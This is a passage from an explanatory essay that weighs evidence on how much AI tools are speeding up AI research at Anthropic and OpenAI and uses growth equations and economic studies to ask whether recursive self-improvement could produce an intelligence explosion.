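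Another possible cause of the acceleration is the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three of four measures of ability, apparently because of these models, which improved two to three times as fast as others. METR's comparison period begins before reasoning models came onto the market, so some of Anthropic's acceleration could come from the switch to them, even if AI did none of the research behind it.

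Based on the evidence, AI is probably speeding up Anthropic's research by a meaningful amount, but speedups of 1.2x and 2x are both still plausible. According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that their expectations biased them toward finding one.

### Why researchers' own estimates are unreliable

Anthropic staff put the benefit much higher in informal Slack polls, where they voted by adding emoji to a message. On average, those who used the most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive in October as they would have been without AI. Infobae reports that METR treated the answers as very weak evidence. Even accurate answers would not show that the company was moving 12 times faster, because an experiment that takes an afternoon to set up may still have to wait weeks for a training run.

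People can also be wrong about whether AI helps them at all. In a 2025 METR trial, summarised in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, 16 experienced programmers completed 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden for each task. Afterwards they estimated that AI had cut their time by 20%, but it had increased it by 19%.

The models in that trial are now long out of date. By February 2026, METR (2026) believed that AI was speeding programmers up more than in early 2025, but it could no longer measure the effect well. This was because it had cut participants' pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who took part, and because it could not reliably record the time of people who ran several agents at once.

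A later survey by METR (2026) separated gains in speed from gains in value. If a researcher asks an agent for ten extra charts that would have taken a day to draw by hand, the researcher has saved a day but may have gained almost nothing, because nobody would have wanted the charts without AI. Estimates of time saved can therefore exaggerate the benefit. They can also miss some of it if AI makes a more valuable project possible. When Anthropic relied on a staff survey in its February risk report, METR (2026) objected to the small sample and the framing of the questions, and found that the summary had counted a missing answer as a "no".

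### Code, speed and the share of work that AI leads

Counting code doesn't rely on people's memories or opinions, but it is an imperfect measure of productivity. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity.

Research could speed up much less than coding does. If writing code took up half of a researcher's time and is now eight times faster, the whole job takes 0.5 + 0.5/8, or about 56%, of the time it took before, which makes the researcher 1.8 times as fast. To become twice as fast, the researcher would have had to spend at least 57% of the time on code. This calculation assumes that the mix of work stays the same, but people shift towards work that has become faster. In one of METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argued that, under standard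 economic assumptions, eight times as much code implies that coding agents alone make individual Anthropic researchers more than twice as productive.

In September, Anthropic also published an estimate that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The increase is large, but the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models of how much models contribute. It also does not measure speed. If Claude did that 26% without taking up anyone's time, and the rest went on as before, the researchers would finish everything in 74% of the time, a 1.35-fold speed-up. Help with the remaining work could raise this figure, and time spent supervising Claude would lower it.

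The commentator Benjamin Todd, quoted by thezvi, extended Anthropic's trend and found that Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027. This assumes the remaining work will be no harder to hand over than the first quarter was, but developers probably hand over the easiest work first.

A controlled comparison of two models avoids many of these difficulties. In a pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR randomly assigned participants to use Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to speed up the same program, which trains a model further. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the level that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast.

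The design is strong because the study assigns the better model at random and the program's running time is easy to measure. But the study covers only one well-specified task, and it compares one model with another rather than with no help. It is good evidence that a newer model can speed up at least one kind of AI research, and the same method would work for less well-specified tasks if someone could grade them.

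### What OpenAI's agents can do

OpenAI has published more detail than Anthropic about the tasks its agents complete. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue.

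By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). In June, the agents had worked fewer hours than the people. These figures measure effort, though, and an agent can spend a whole day on an approach that fails. Experiments per active experimenter also reached a record in August, but more computation had become available at the same time.

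A second OpenAI post from November, also called *Research acceleration*, estimates how often agents finish tasks on their own. Between March and October, the rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI also asked researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answers to two separate questions were 40% of their team's headcount and 30% of its computing power.

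These answers imply a gain much smaller than twelvefold. If six people with agents are worth as much as ten without, each of the six does the work of about 1.7 unassisted people. The figure comes from a different company and a hypothetical question, but people probably answer more carefully when they have to state a trade-off than when they vote with emoji.

Success varied a lot with the kind of work. The table combines OpenAI's August to October figures for particular tasks and broader categories, as reported in TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

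| Kind of work | Agents' estimated success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Writing the software that runs finished models | 25% |

Agents also struggled with research judgment, experiment planning and software quality. Work that looked finished could contain mistakes that took people a lot of effort to correct.

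The time needed to find such mistakes can determine whether an agent is worth using, because this search, like every other, depends on an accurate, quick test. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours, an agent has a 46% chance of completing it, and the researcher does it by hand if the agent fails. If checking the agent's work takes half an hour, the average time falls to 0.5 + 0.54 × 3, or about 2.1 hours. If checking takes an hour and a half, the average is about 3.1 hours, which is longer than doing the task without the agent.

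Naam uses the data from OpenAI and Google to argue that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what agents can do in real research. At Google, agents succeed 80% of the time only on tasks that would take a person about nine minutes. At OpenAI, the figure is about 16 minutes after Naam adjusts for unclear instructions and faulty tools. Estimates based on benchmark scores are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively.

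Part of the gap arises because the benchmark times are those of a generally skilled programmer, and an expert on the particular project may be up to ten times faster. Even if we allow for the full factor of ten, the benchmark estimates are three to four times too long. The 80% standard is also demanding. OpenAI's agents complete nearly half of the tasks that take two to four hours, so their success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer, and many of the failures must have causes other than length. Naam's figures are a good argument against leaving agents unsupervised, but they don't show that agents are useless for longer work.

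### From tasks to whole papers

A research project also requires someone to choose the experiments, interpret the results and notice when an idea isn't working. A 2026 "shadow evaluation" tested agents on that larger job by giving them the research questions from two unpublished papers, along with six days and $3,000. The original authors scored one of the agents' papers 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6.

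The original papers were unpublished, so the agents could not have copied the answers, and the graders knew the problems better than anyone. But graders who have already solved a problem may grade a different approach too harshly, and two papers are too few to estimate how often agents would succeed. The low scores are still consistent with OpenAI's report that its own agents contribute to every stage of research but rarely do the high-level planning, and with METR's account that models at Anthropic help researchers much more than they replace them.

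A company can gain a great deal from AI systems that cannot write a good paper alone. If agents cut the time to test an idea from two days to an afternoon, a researcher with good judgment can test several times as many ideas. The researcher's judgment then limits progress more than testing time does, so better agents will help less unless they also improve at choosing what to test.

### Broad ability or trained coding skill?

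The speed-up could come from broad problem-solving ability or from coding skill that developers specifically trained. If it comes from broad ability, it should extend to planning and judgment as models improve. If it comes from coding skill, it may not extend to work that has no automatic test until developers find a way to train for that too.

In OpenAI's data, agents succeeded more often at communication and analysis than at writing software, which is weak evidence that coding isn't the whole explanation. The evidence is weak because the tasks differ in difficulty. Monitoring a training run may mean noticing that a number has stopped falling, while software that serves millions of users has to work in many unusual situations. Researchers also choose which tasks to give to agents, and presumably keep for themselves many that they expect an agent to fail.

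Other evidence suggests that trained skill is the explanation. Agents still struggle with planning and judgment, where developers have few automatic tests to train on, and METR's main conclusion covers only well-specified tasks. The Frontis-MA1 experiment showed that training a model on machine-learning programs can make it much better at writing them. Both explanations can be true, since a model may need broad ability to benefit from such training.

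OpenAI could learn more by tracking its success rates for each kind of work over time while holding task difficulty constant. Broad ability would be the better explanation if planning, without any special training, improved about as fast as coding. Outsiders can't easily check this because they don't know what the companies train their models to do. Public tests may not settle it either. In the November update in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

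METR's random assignment could provide a more direct answer. A developer would make two copies of a model and train one of them further on programming alone. Researchers would be randomly assigned one copy to help them speed up a program, as in the pilot, and choose the most promising of 20 proposed experiments. Someone would later run all 20. The benefit of the extra training would be specific to coding if it helped only with the program, and broader if it helped with both jobs.

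The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard in the shortest time, offers another kind of evidence. In April 2026, METR classified the contributions of humans and agents to the contest, and its *Notes* present the analysis as a way to learn about the acceleration of AI research. Anyone can inspect the entries, unlike most of the evidence from Anthropic. How general the agents' ability appears would depend partly on whether they mostly adjusted settings and reused known methods or also introduced new ones. Even a new method would leave some doubt about their judgment, because the contest supplies the goal and an exact test, which researchers at AI companies often have to work out themselves.

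## Does each improvement make the next one easier?

Premise 4 of the search argument is that a better-designed system is better at searching, so the process repeats. This repetition leads to an intelligence explosion only if the system's ability grows faster than the difficulty of finding the next improvement.

### A growth equation

Economists describe this race with an equation that they also use for technology in general. Let y be the speed at which a system does research, relative to its speed at the start, so that y = 1 at t = 0. Then let

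dy/dt = y^(1−β).

β measures how much faster difficulty grows than ability. Each time y doubles, the next doubling takes 2^(1+β) times as much research as the last one. But the system now works twice as fast, so the doubling takes only 2^β times as long.

| β | Research needed for each doubling, compared with the last | Time needed, compared with the last | y at t = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.83 times | 1.41 times | 36 |
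| 0 | 2 times | the same | about 22,000 |
| −0.5 | 1.41 times | 0.71 times | none (infinite at t = 2) |

Even in the last row, each doubling takes 41% more research than the one before, though it takes less time. The first row can also look like acceleration, because y is rising six times as fast at t = 10 as it was at the start, but its growth rate has fallen from 100% to 17% per unit of time.

The infinity at t = 2 has no physical meaning. At t = 1.999, y is 4 million. If t is in years, the next doubling would take about two and a half hours, far less time than it takes to train and test a large model. The equation assumes that every improvement takes effect immediately, and that computers, electricity and better designs never run out. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) proves that growth can reach infinity in a finite time only if the time needed to go around the feedback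 loop shrinks rapidly towards zero.

Ord also points out that growth can be faster than exponential without ever becoming infinite. For example, suppose each generation of AI takes a year to build, and the first multiplies ability by two, the second by four, the third by eight, and so on. After ten years, ability is about 36 million billion times what it was, but still finite.

### Yudkowsky's case for strong returns

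The fullest early defence of premise 4 is Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). Yudkowsky illustrates the threshold with the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led to an average of 1.0006 new ones, which was enough to double the reaction every two minutes. With an average below one, the reaction would have died out. Yudkowsky does not offer the comparison as evidence that AI will cross such a threshold.

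The main evidence comes from human evolution. It did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as it had taken to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. Steady selection pressure therefore seems to have produced steady gains. In the growth equation, this gives a β of zero, or a negative β if evolution's returns were rising. An AI system that improved itself would instead apply its own growing ability.

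Yudkowsky adds that people have never been able to use their discoveries to redesign their own brains. Agriculture, science and computers all came from brains of essentially the same design. An AI system could give itself more hardware, run faster and rewrite its algorithms. He also sees no reason for improvement to suddenly become harder just above the human level, since evolution only recently produced brains that can do science.

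Nobody can measure ability in fossils on a scale that would show whether the two steps were equally large, so the fossil record is the argument's weak point. Yudkowsky calls the comparison oversimplified and accepts that selection for intelligence probably grew stronger over the period, which could hide diminishing returns. Improving brains by mutation may also be much harder or much easier than improving AI by engineering.

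Yudkowsky predicted that a mind improving itself without outside help would either stall or take off, with only a narrow range between the two. The experiments so far fit the prediction of stalling, since Eurisko stagnated and the gains of later self-editing programs shrank. None of these systems took off, so they provide no evidence for that part of the prediction.

### Bottlenecks and universal learners

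François Chollet's 2017 essay *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* argues that intelligence depends on its situation. A human brain achieves little without a body, an upbringing and a culture, and much of what people call their intelligence is stored in language, books and tools. Improving the brain alone would therefore bring limited gains. Chollet also argues that science is already a self-improving system, but makes roughly steady progress despite exponentially growing effort, because whenever one part improves, another becomes the bottleneck.

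The best reply to the first point is that AI systems start within civilisation. They learn from its books, use its tools and can run in thousands of copies. John Storrs Hall (2007) had already made a related argument in *Self-improving AI*. He asks whether there is a level of ability, which he calls universality, above which a learner can improve itself without limit. Being able to build its equal would not be enough, since the new machine could be stuck at the same level.

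Hall takes the evidence against universality seriously. Chimpanzees learn, but they will never build an AI system as capable as a chimpanzee, and every self-improving program up to 2007 had eventually stopped improving. A fast learner also needs strong built-in assumptions, which limit what it can learn. In favor of universality, Neanderthal technology hardly changed for 100,000 years, while modern humans spread across the planet by inventing things. Individual scientists get stuck in their assumptions, but a scientific community contains people with many different assumptions, and eventually someone's assumptions fit the problem.

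Hall concludes that the community has reached universality even if the average person falls just short of it. If engineers can build a machine with the ability of a research scientist, they can build a community of such machines. This answers Chollet's objection that a single brain could never manage it.

It does not answer his objection about speed. A learner with a β of 0.5 also improves without limit, but its percentage gains keep shrinking. Science has not hit a ceiling so far, but that is weak evidence that it has none. Hall himself expected a slow take-off, partly because he thought the first human-level AI systems would work as secretaries and truck drivers rather than programmers. Programming turned out to be one of the first skills that AI mastered, which removes that reason.

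### Ideas are getting harder to find

Chollet's claim about science has good support from economics. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom and colleagues compared research effort with results in several industries and found that steady growth takes more and more research. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* uses their best-known example, in which investment in semiconductors rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2011 while the computing power of a chip rose about a million-fold.

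This example also supports the other side. A million-fold rise is 20 doublings, so if each doubling took 18 times as much research at the end as at the beginning, each needed only about 16% more than the one before. If each doubling had also made chip designers twice as productive, progress would have accelerated sharply. That hypothetical case corresponds to a β of about −0.8 in the growth equation. Progress did not accelerate this way because a chip that is twice as fast does not make its designers twice as productive.

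However, Bloom and colleagues found that returns fell much more steeply in the US economy as a whole than in chips. For AI, 80,000 Hours says the decisive question is whether doubling research effort, with the same number of chips, would at least double the quality of the algorithms. Estimates from past research are consistent with either answer.

The philosopher David Thorstad combines several of these objections in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*. He argues that ideas get harder to find, that bottlenecks and physical limits slow growth, and that exponential growth in computing power tends to produce only linear improvements in performance. In chess, for example, each doubling of a program's computing power adds a roughly constant number of rating points.

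Whether that counts as a diminishing return depends on the scale. On the standard chess scale, each 400-point gain multiplies a player's odds by ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in odds. Neither rating nor odds measures how much a stronger system would speed up research. Thorstad's argument about the burden of proof is harder to answer. Anyone who predicts that growth will accelerate for a long time needs strong evidence, and for decades there was almost no data on the feedback. Economists have only recently begun to estimate its strength.

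### Can more researchers make up for too few computers?

AI research needs computing power as well as ideas, because researchers test most ideas by training models. If the number of AI researchers grows but computing power doesn't, progress may stall. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimate how well research labour can replace computing power, as measured by the *elasticity of substitution*, σ. When σ is above 1, extra labour can make up for scarce computing power, perhaps through better choice of experiments. When it is below 1, scarce computing power limits progress however much labour is added.

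Suppose labour and computing power carry equal weight, and the number of researchers rises a hundredfold while computing power stays the same. With σ = 2.58, the effective amount of research rises about 35-fold. With σ = 0.5, even an unlimited number of researchers could at most double it.

Whitfill and Wu used data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. Over that period computing power became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies used far more of it per employee. If raw computing power is what matters, the companies readily substituted it for labor, and the estimated σ is 2.58.

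But the leading models also grew. If a useful experiment has to be nearly as large as the leading model, the price of an experiment rose faster than wages. The companies still spent a growing share of their money on experiments, as they would if researchers could not replace experiments. Under this assumption about experiment size, the estimate of σ is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

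The two answers differ because they assume different things about how large a useful experiment must be. If AI systems got steadily better at predicting the behavior of large models from small ones, the shortage would ease even under the second assumption. The data are too limited to show which answer is right. There are only 27 yearly observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that computing for research was always a third of computing for training. If that ratio changed, the second estimate could be badly wrong.

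Even with unlimited computers, some research steps would have to wait for others to finish. In a July 2026 report for Epoch AI, the economist Phil Trammell asks whether limits to parallel work could delay an intelligence explosion. Standard models infer the strength of the feedback from how fast algorithms and research inputs grew in the past. Epoch AI explains that this calculation must also include any limit on how much research can run in parallel. If a 24-month project includes three months of steps that must be done in order, it will take at least three months no matter how many workers are added. Researchers that think faster would shorten those steps, but more copies of the same researcher would not, and neither would much shorten a training run that lasts weeks.

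### Feedback through chips and money

A shortage of computers may not last if better AI helps produce more of them. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds two kinds of feedback to the software loop. Progress in one field of research helps other fields, and a richer economy pays for more research. In their simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5% of work elsewhere leads to a "singularity" within six years. They find that bottlenecks don't change this result if automation spreads fast enough.

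The singularity is again a point at which a formula becomes infinite, so the six-year figure is best read as a sign of very fast growth. The simulation also assumes that software research is fully automated from the start, which no company has achieved. The simulation is strong evidence that diminishing returns alone do not rule out explosive growth, but much weaker evidence about when it might happen.

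*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from the Oxford research institute Forethought, argues that feedback in software might be enough by itself once AI automates AI research. In another piece, Forethought puts the chance of this at about 50%, compared with about 65% for feedback through better chip designs and 80% for feedback through the production of more chips. These estimates are judgments based on qualitative arguments. The likelier loops are also slower, since a chip factory takes years to build.

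### Measuring the whole loop

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) is the most complete attempt to measure the feedback. The core loop has two links: better algorithms make models more capable, and more capable models help find better algorithms. The strength of each link is an *elasticity*, the percentage by which the link's output rises when its input rises by 1%. Multiplying the elasticities gives the strength of the loop.

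For example, suppose that 1% better algorithms make models 2% more capable, and that a 1% gain in capability speeds up the discovery of new algorithms by 0.2%. The loop then has a strength of 2 × 0.2 = 0.4. Existing algorithms also affect discovery directly. Researchers can build on them, which speeds up discovery, but the easy ideas have already been used, which slows it down. If the net direct effect of 1% better algorithms is to speed up discovery by another 0.3%, the total strength is 0.7.

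Progress keeps accelerating on its own when the total is above 1, which corresponds to a negative β. At a total of 0.7, it slows down unless people keep adding staff or computers. If the models became twice as useful for research, the loop's strength would rise to 0.8 and the total to 1.1, just above the threshold. Because the elasticities multiply, one low elasticity is enough to keep the whole loop weak.

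To apply this to real data, Cunningham and colleagues start from estimates that algorithms become about three times as efficient each year and that the research effort behind them also roughly triples. For the loop to sustain that pace on its own, each tripling of efficiency would have to triple research effort. Tripling efficiency is worth about seven points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so each point would have to make AI research about 15% more productive.

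The actual figure appears to be lower. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and by 2026 Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain in productivity. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think even this is too high, because the staff probably overestimated their gains and because labour is only one of the inputs to research.

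However, this result could change with different growth estimates or a closer look at recent gains. One estimate the economists cite has algorithms improving tenfold a year. If that is right and research effort still tripled, the threshold would fall to about 7%, and 9% would be enough. If effort grew fivefold while efficiency tripled, the threshold would rise to about 23%. The 9% is also an average over more than a year. If the first eight points had brought no gain and the last eight had brought all of it, the recent figure would be 19% per point. In a note for METR, two of the economists call the calculation very loose and a first draft, and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

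Some evidence suggests that the loop is getting stronger. Anthropic compared its models' decisions about AI research with those of human researchers. Models from 2025 did better than the humans 50% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time in April 2026. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. That suggests the company finds them far more useful now, though the increase doesn't measure how much they improve its research.

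Evidence from the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small model quickly, suggests the opposite. Agents found the first improvements cheaply, but their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run. Returns on human labour fell much more slowly. The agents may have found only the easy improvements, in which case more computing power would add little.

### Narrow gains and growth spurts

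Even a loop that sustains itself need not produce general ability. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow skills that help improve algorithms from the broad skills that matter in the rest of the economy, and only the narrow skills appear in the condition for acceleration. AI could use its skill at writing training code and raising scores on research benchmarks to rapidly improve those same skills, without getting much better at running a business or treating patients. The acceleration would probably extend to mathematics and other fields where answers are easy to check.

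Good's intelligence explosion combines two conclusions, that a system will get better and better at improving itself and that it will overtake people in everything else. For the search argument these are separate, because a system can keep getting better at improving itself on some measure without overtaking people elsewhere. But the first may still lead to the second. A system that is only trying to raise its benchmark scores could discover a way of learning from far fewer examples, which would help in almost every field.

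The loop can also stop producing gains. If training a model involves two necessary steps of equal cost and AI can improve only one of them, removing that step entirely would only halve the total cost. Faster coding likewise speeds up only part of a researcher's job. Cunningham and colleagues call a burst of progress that ends this way a "growth spurt". Similarly, if the program that runs calculations on a chip already uses half of the chip's capacity, improving the program can at most double its speed.

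Some better algorithms help only in larger training runs. One study that Cunningham and colleagues cite found that algorithms for the first stage of training improved 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. AI researchers with a fixed number of computers might therefore miss much of this progress. Cunningham and colleagues plausibly reply that companies may have found algorithms that suit large runs because they expected to build larger computers, and that researchers with fixed hardware would look for different ones.

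### How a weak loop can double the pace

A loop too weak to sustain acceleration can still double the pace of progress, which is roughly what METR estimates has happened at Anthropic. Suppose that new staff and computers alone would improve a company's models by ten points a year. If the loop has half the strength needed to sustain acceleration, those ten points speed up research enough to add five more, the five add 2.5, and so on. The total approaches 20 points a year. It stays there while the company keeps expanding at the same rate, and falls if the expansion slows. At 9% per point against a threshold of 15%, the loop would have a little more than half the necessary strength, which agrees quite well with METR's estimate.

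A doubled pace is still a poor guide to the strength of the loop. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) shows that extra money, staff or computers can speed up progress without bringing the loop any closer to its threshold. A loop that has just crossed the threshold also looks at first like an ordinary speed-up, because each round adds only slightly more than the last. The difference takes longer to appear when rounds are long. If an improvement leads to 1.2 times as much improvement in the next round, and a round takes six months, the effect cannot grow by more than 44% in a year.

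Burtsev proposes measuring whether each gain in research ability becomes more effective at producing the next. One company's data may not be enough to measure this, because companies learn from one another. Suppose there are three laboratories, and a gain at any one of them leads to a further gain 0.6 times as large there and 0.25 times as large at each of the other two. A laboratory working alone would see its gains shrink each round, but if all three make equal gains, each one's next gain is 0.6 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 1.1 times its last. Progress across the industry could then keep accelerating even though no laboratory could sustain the acceleration alone.
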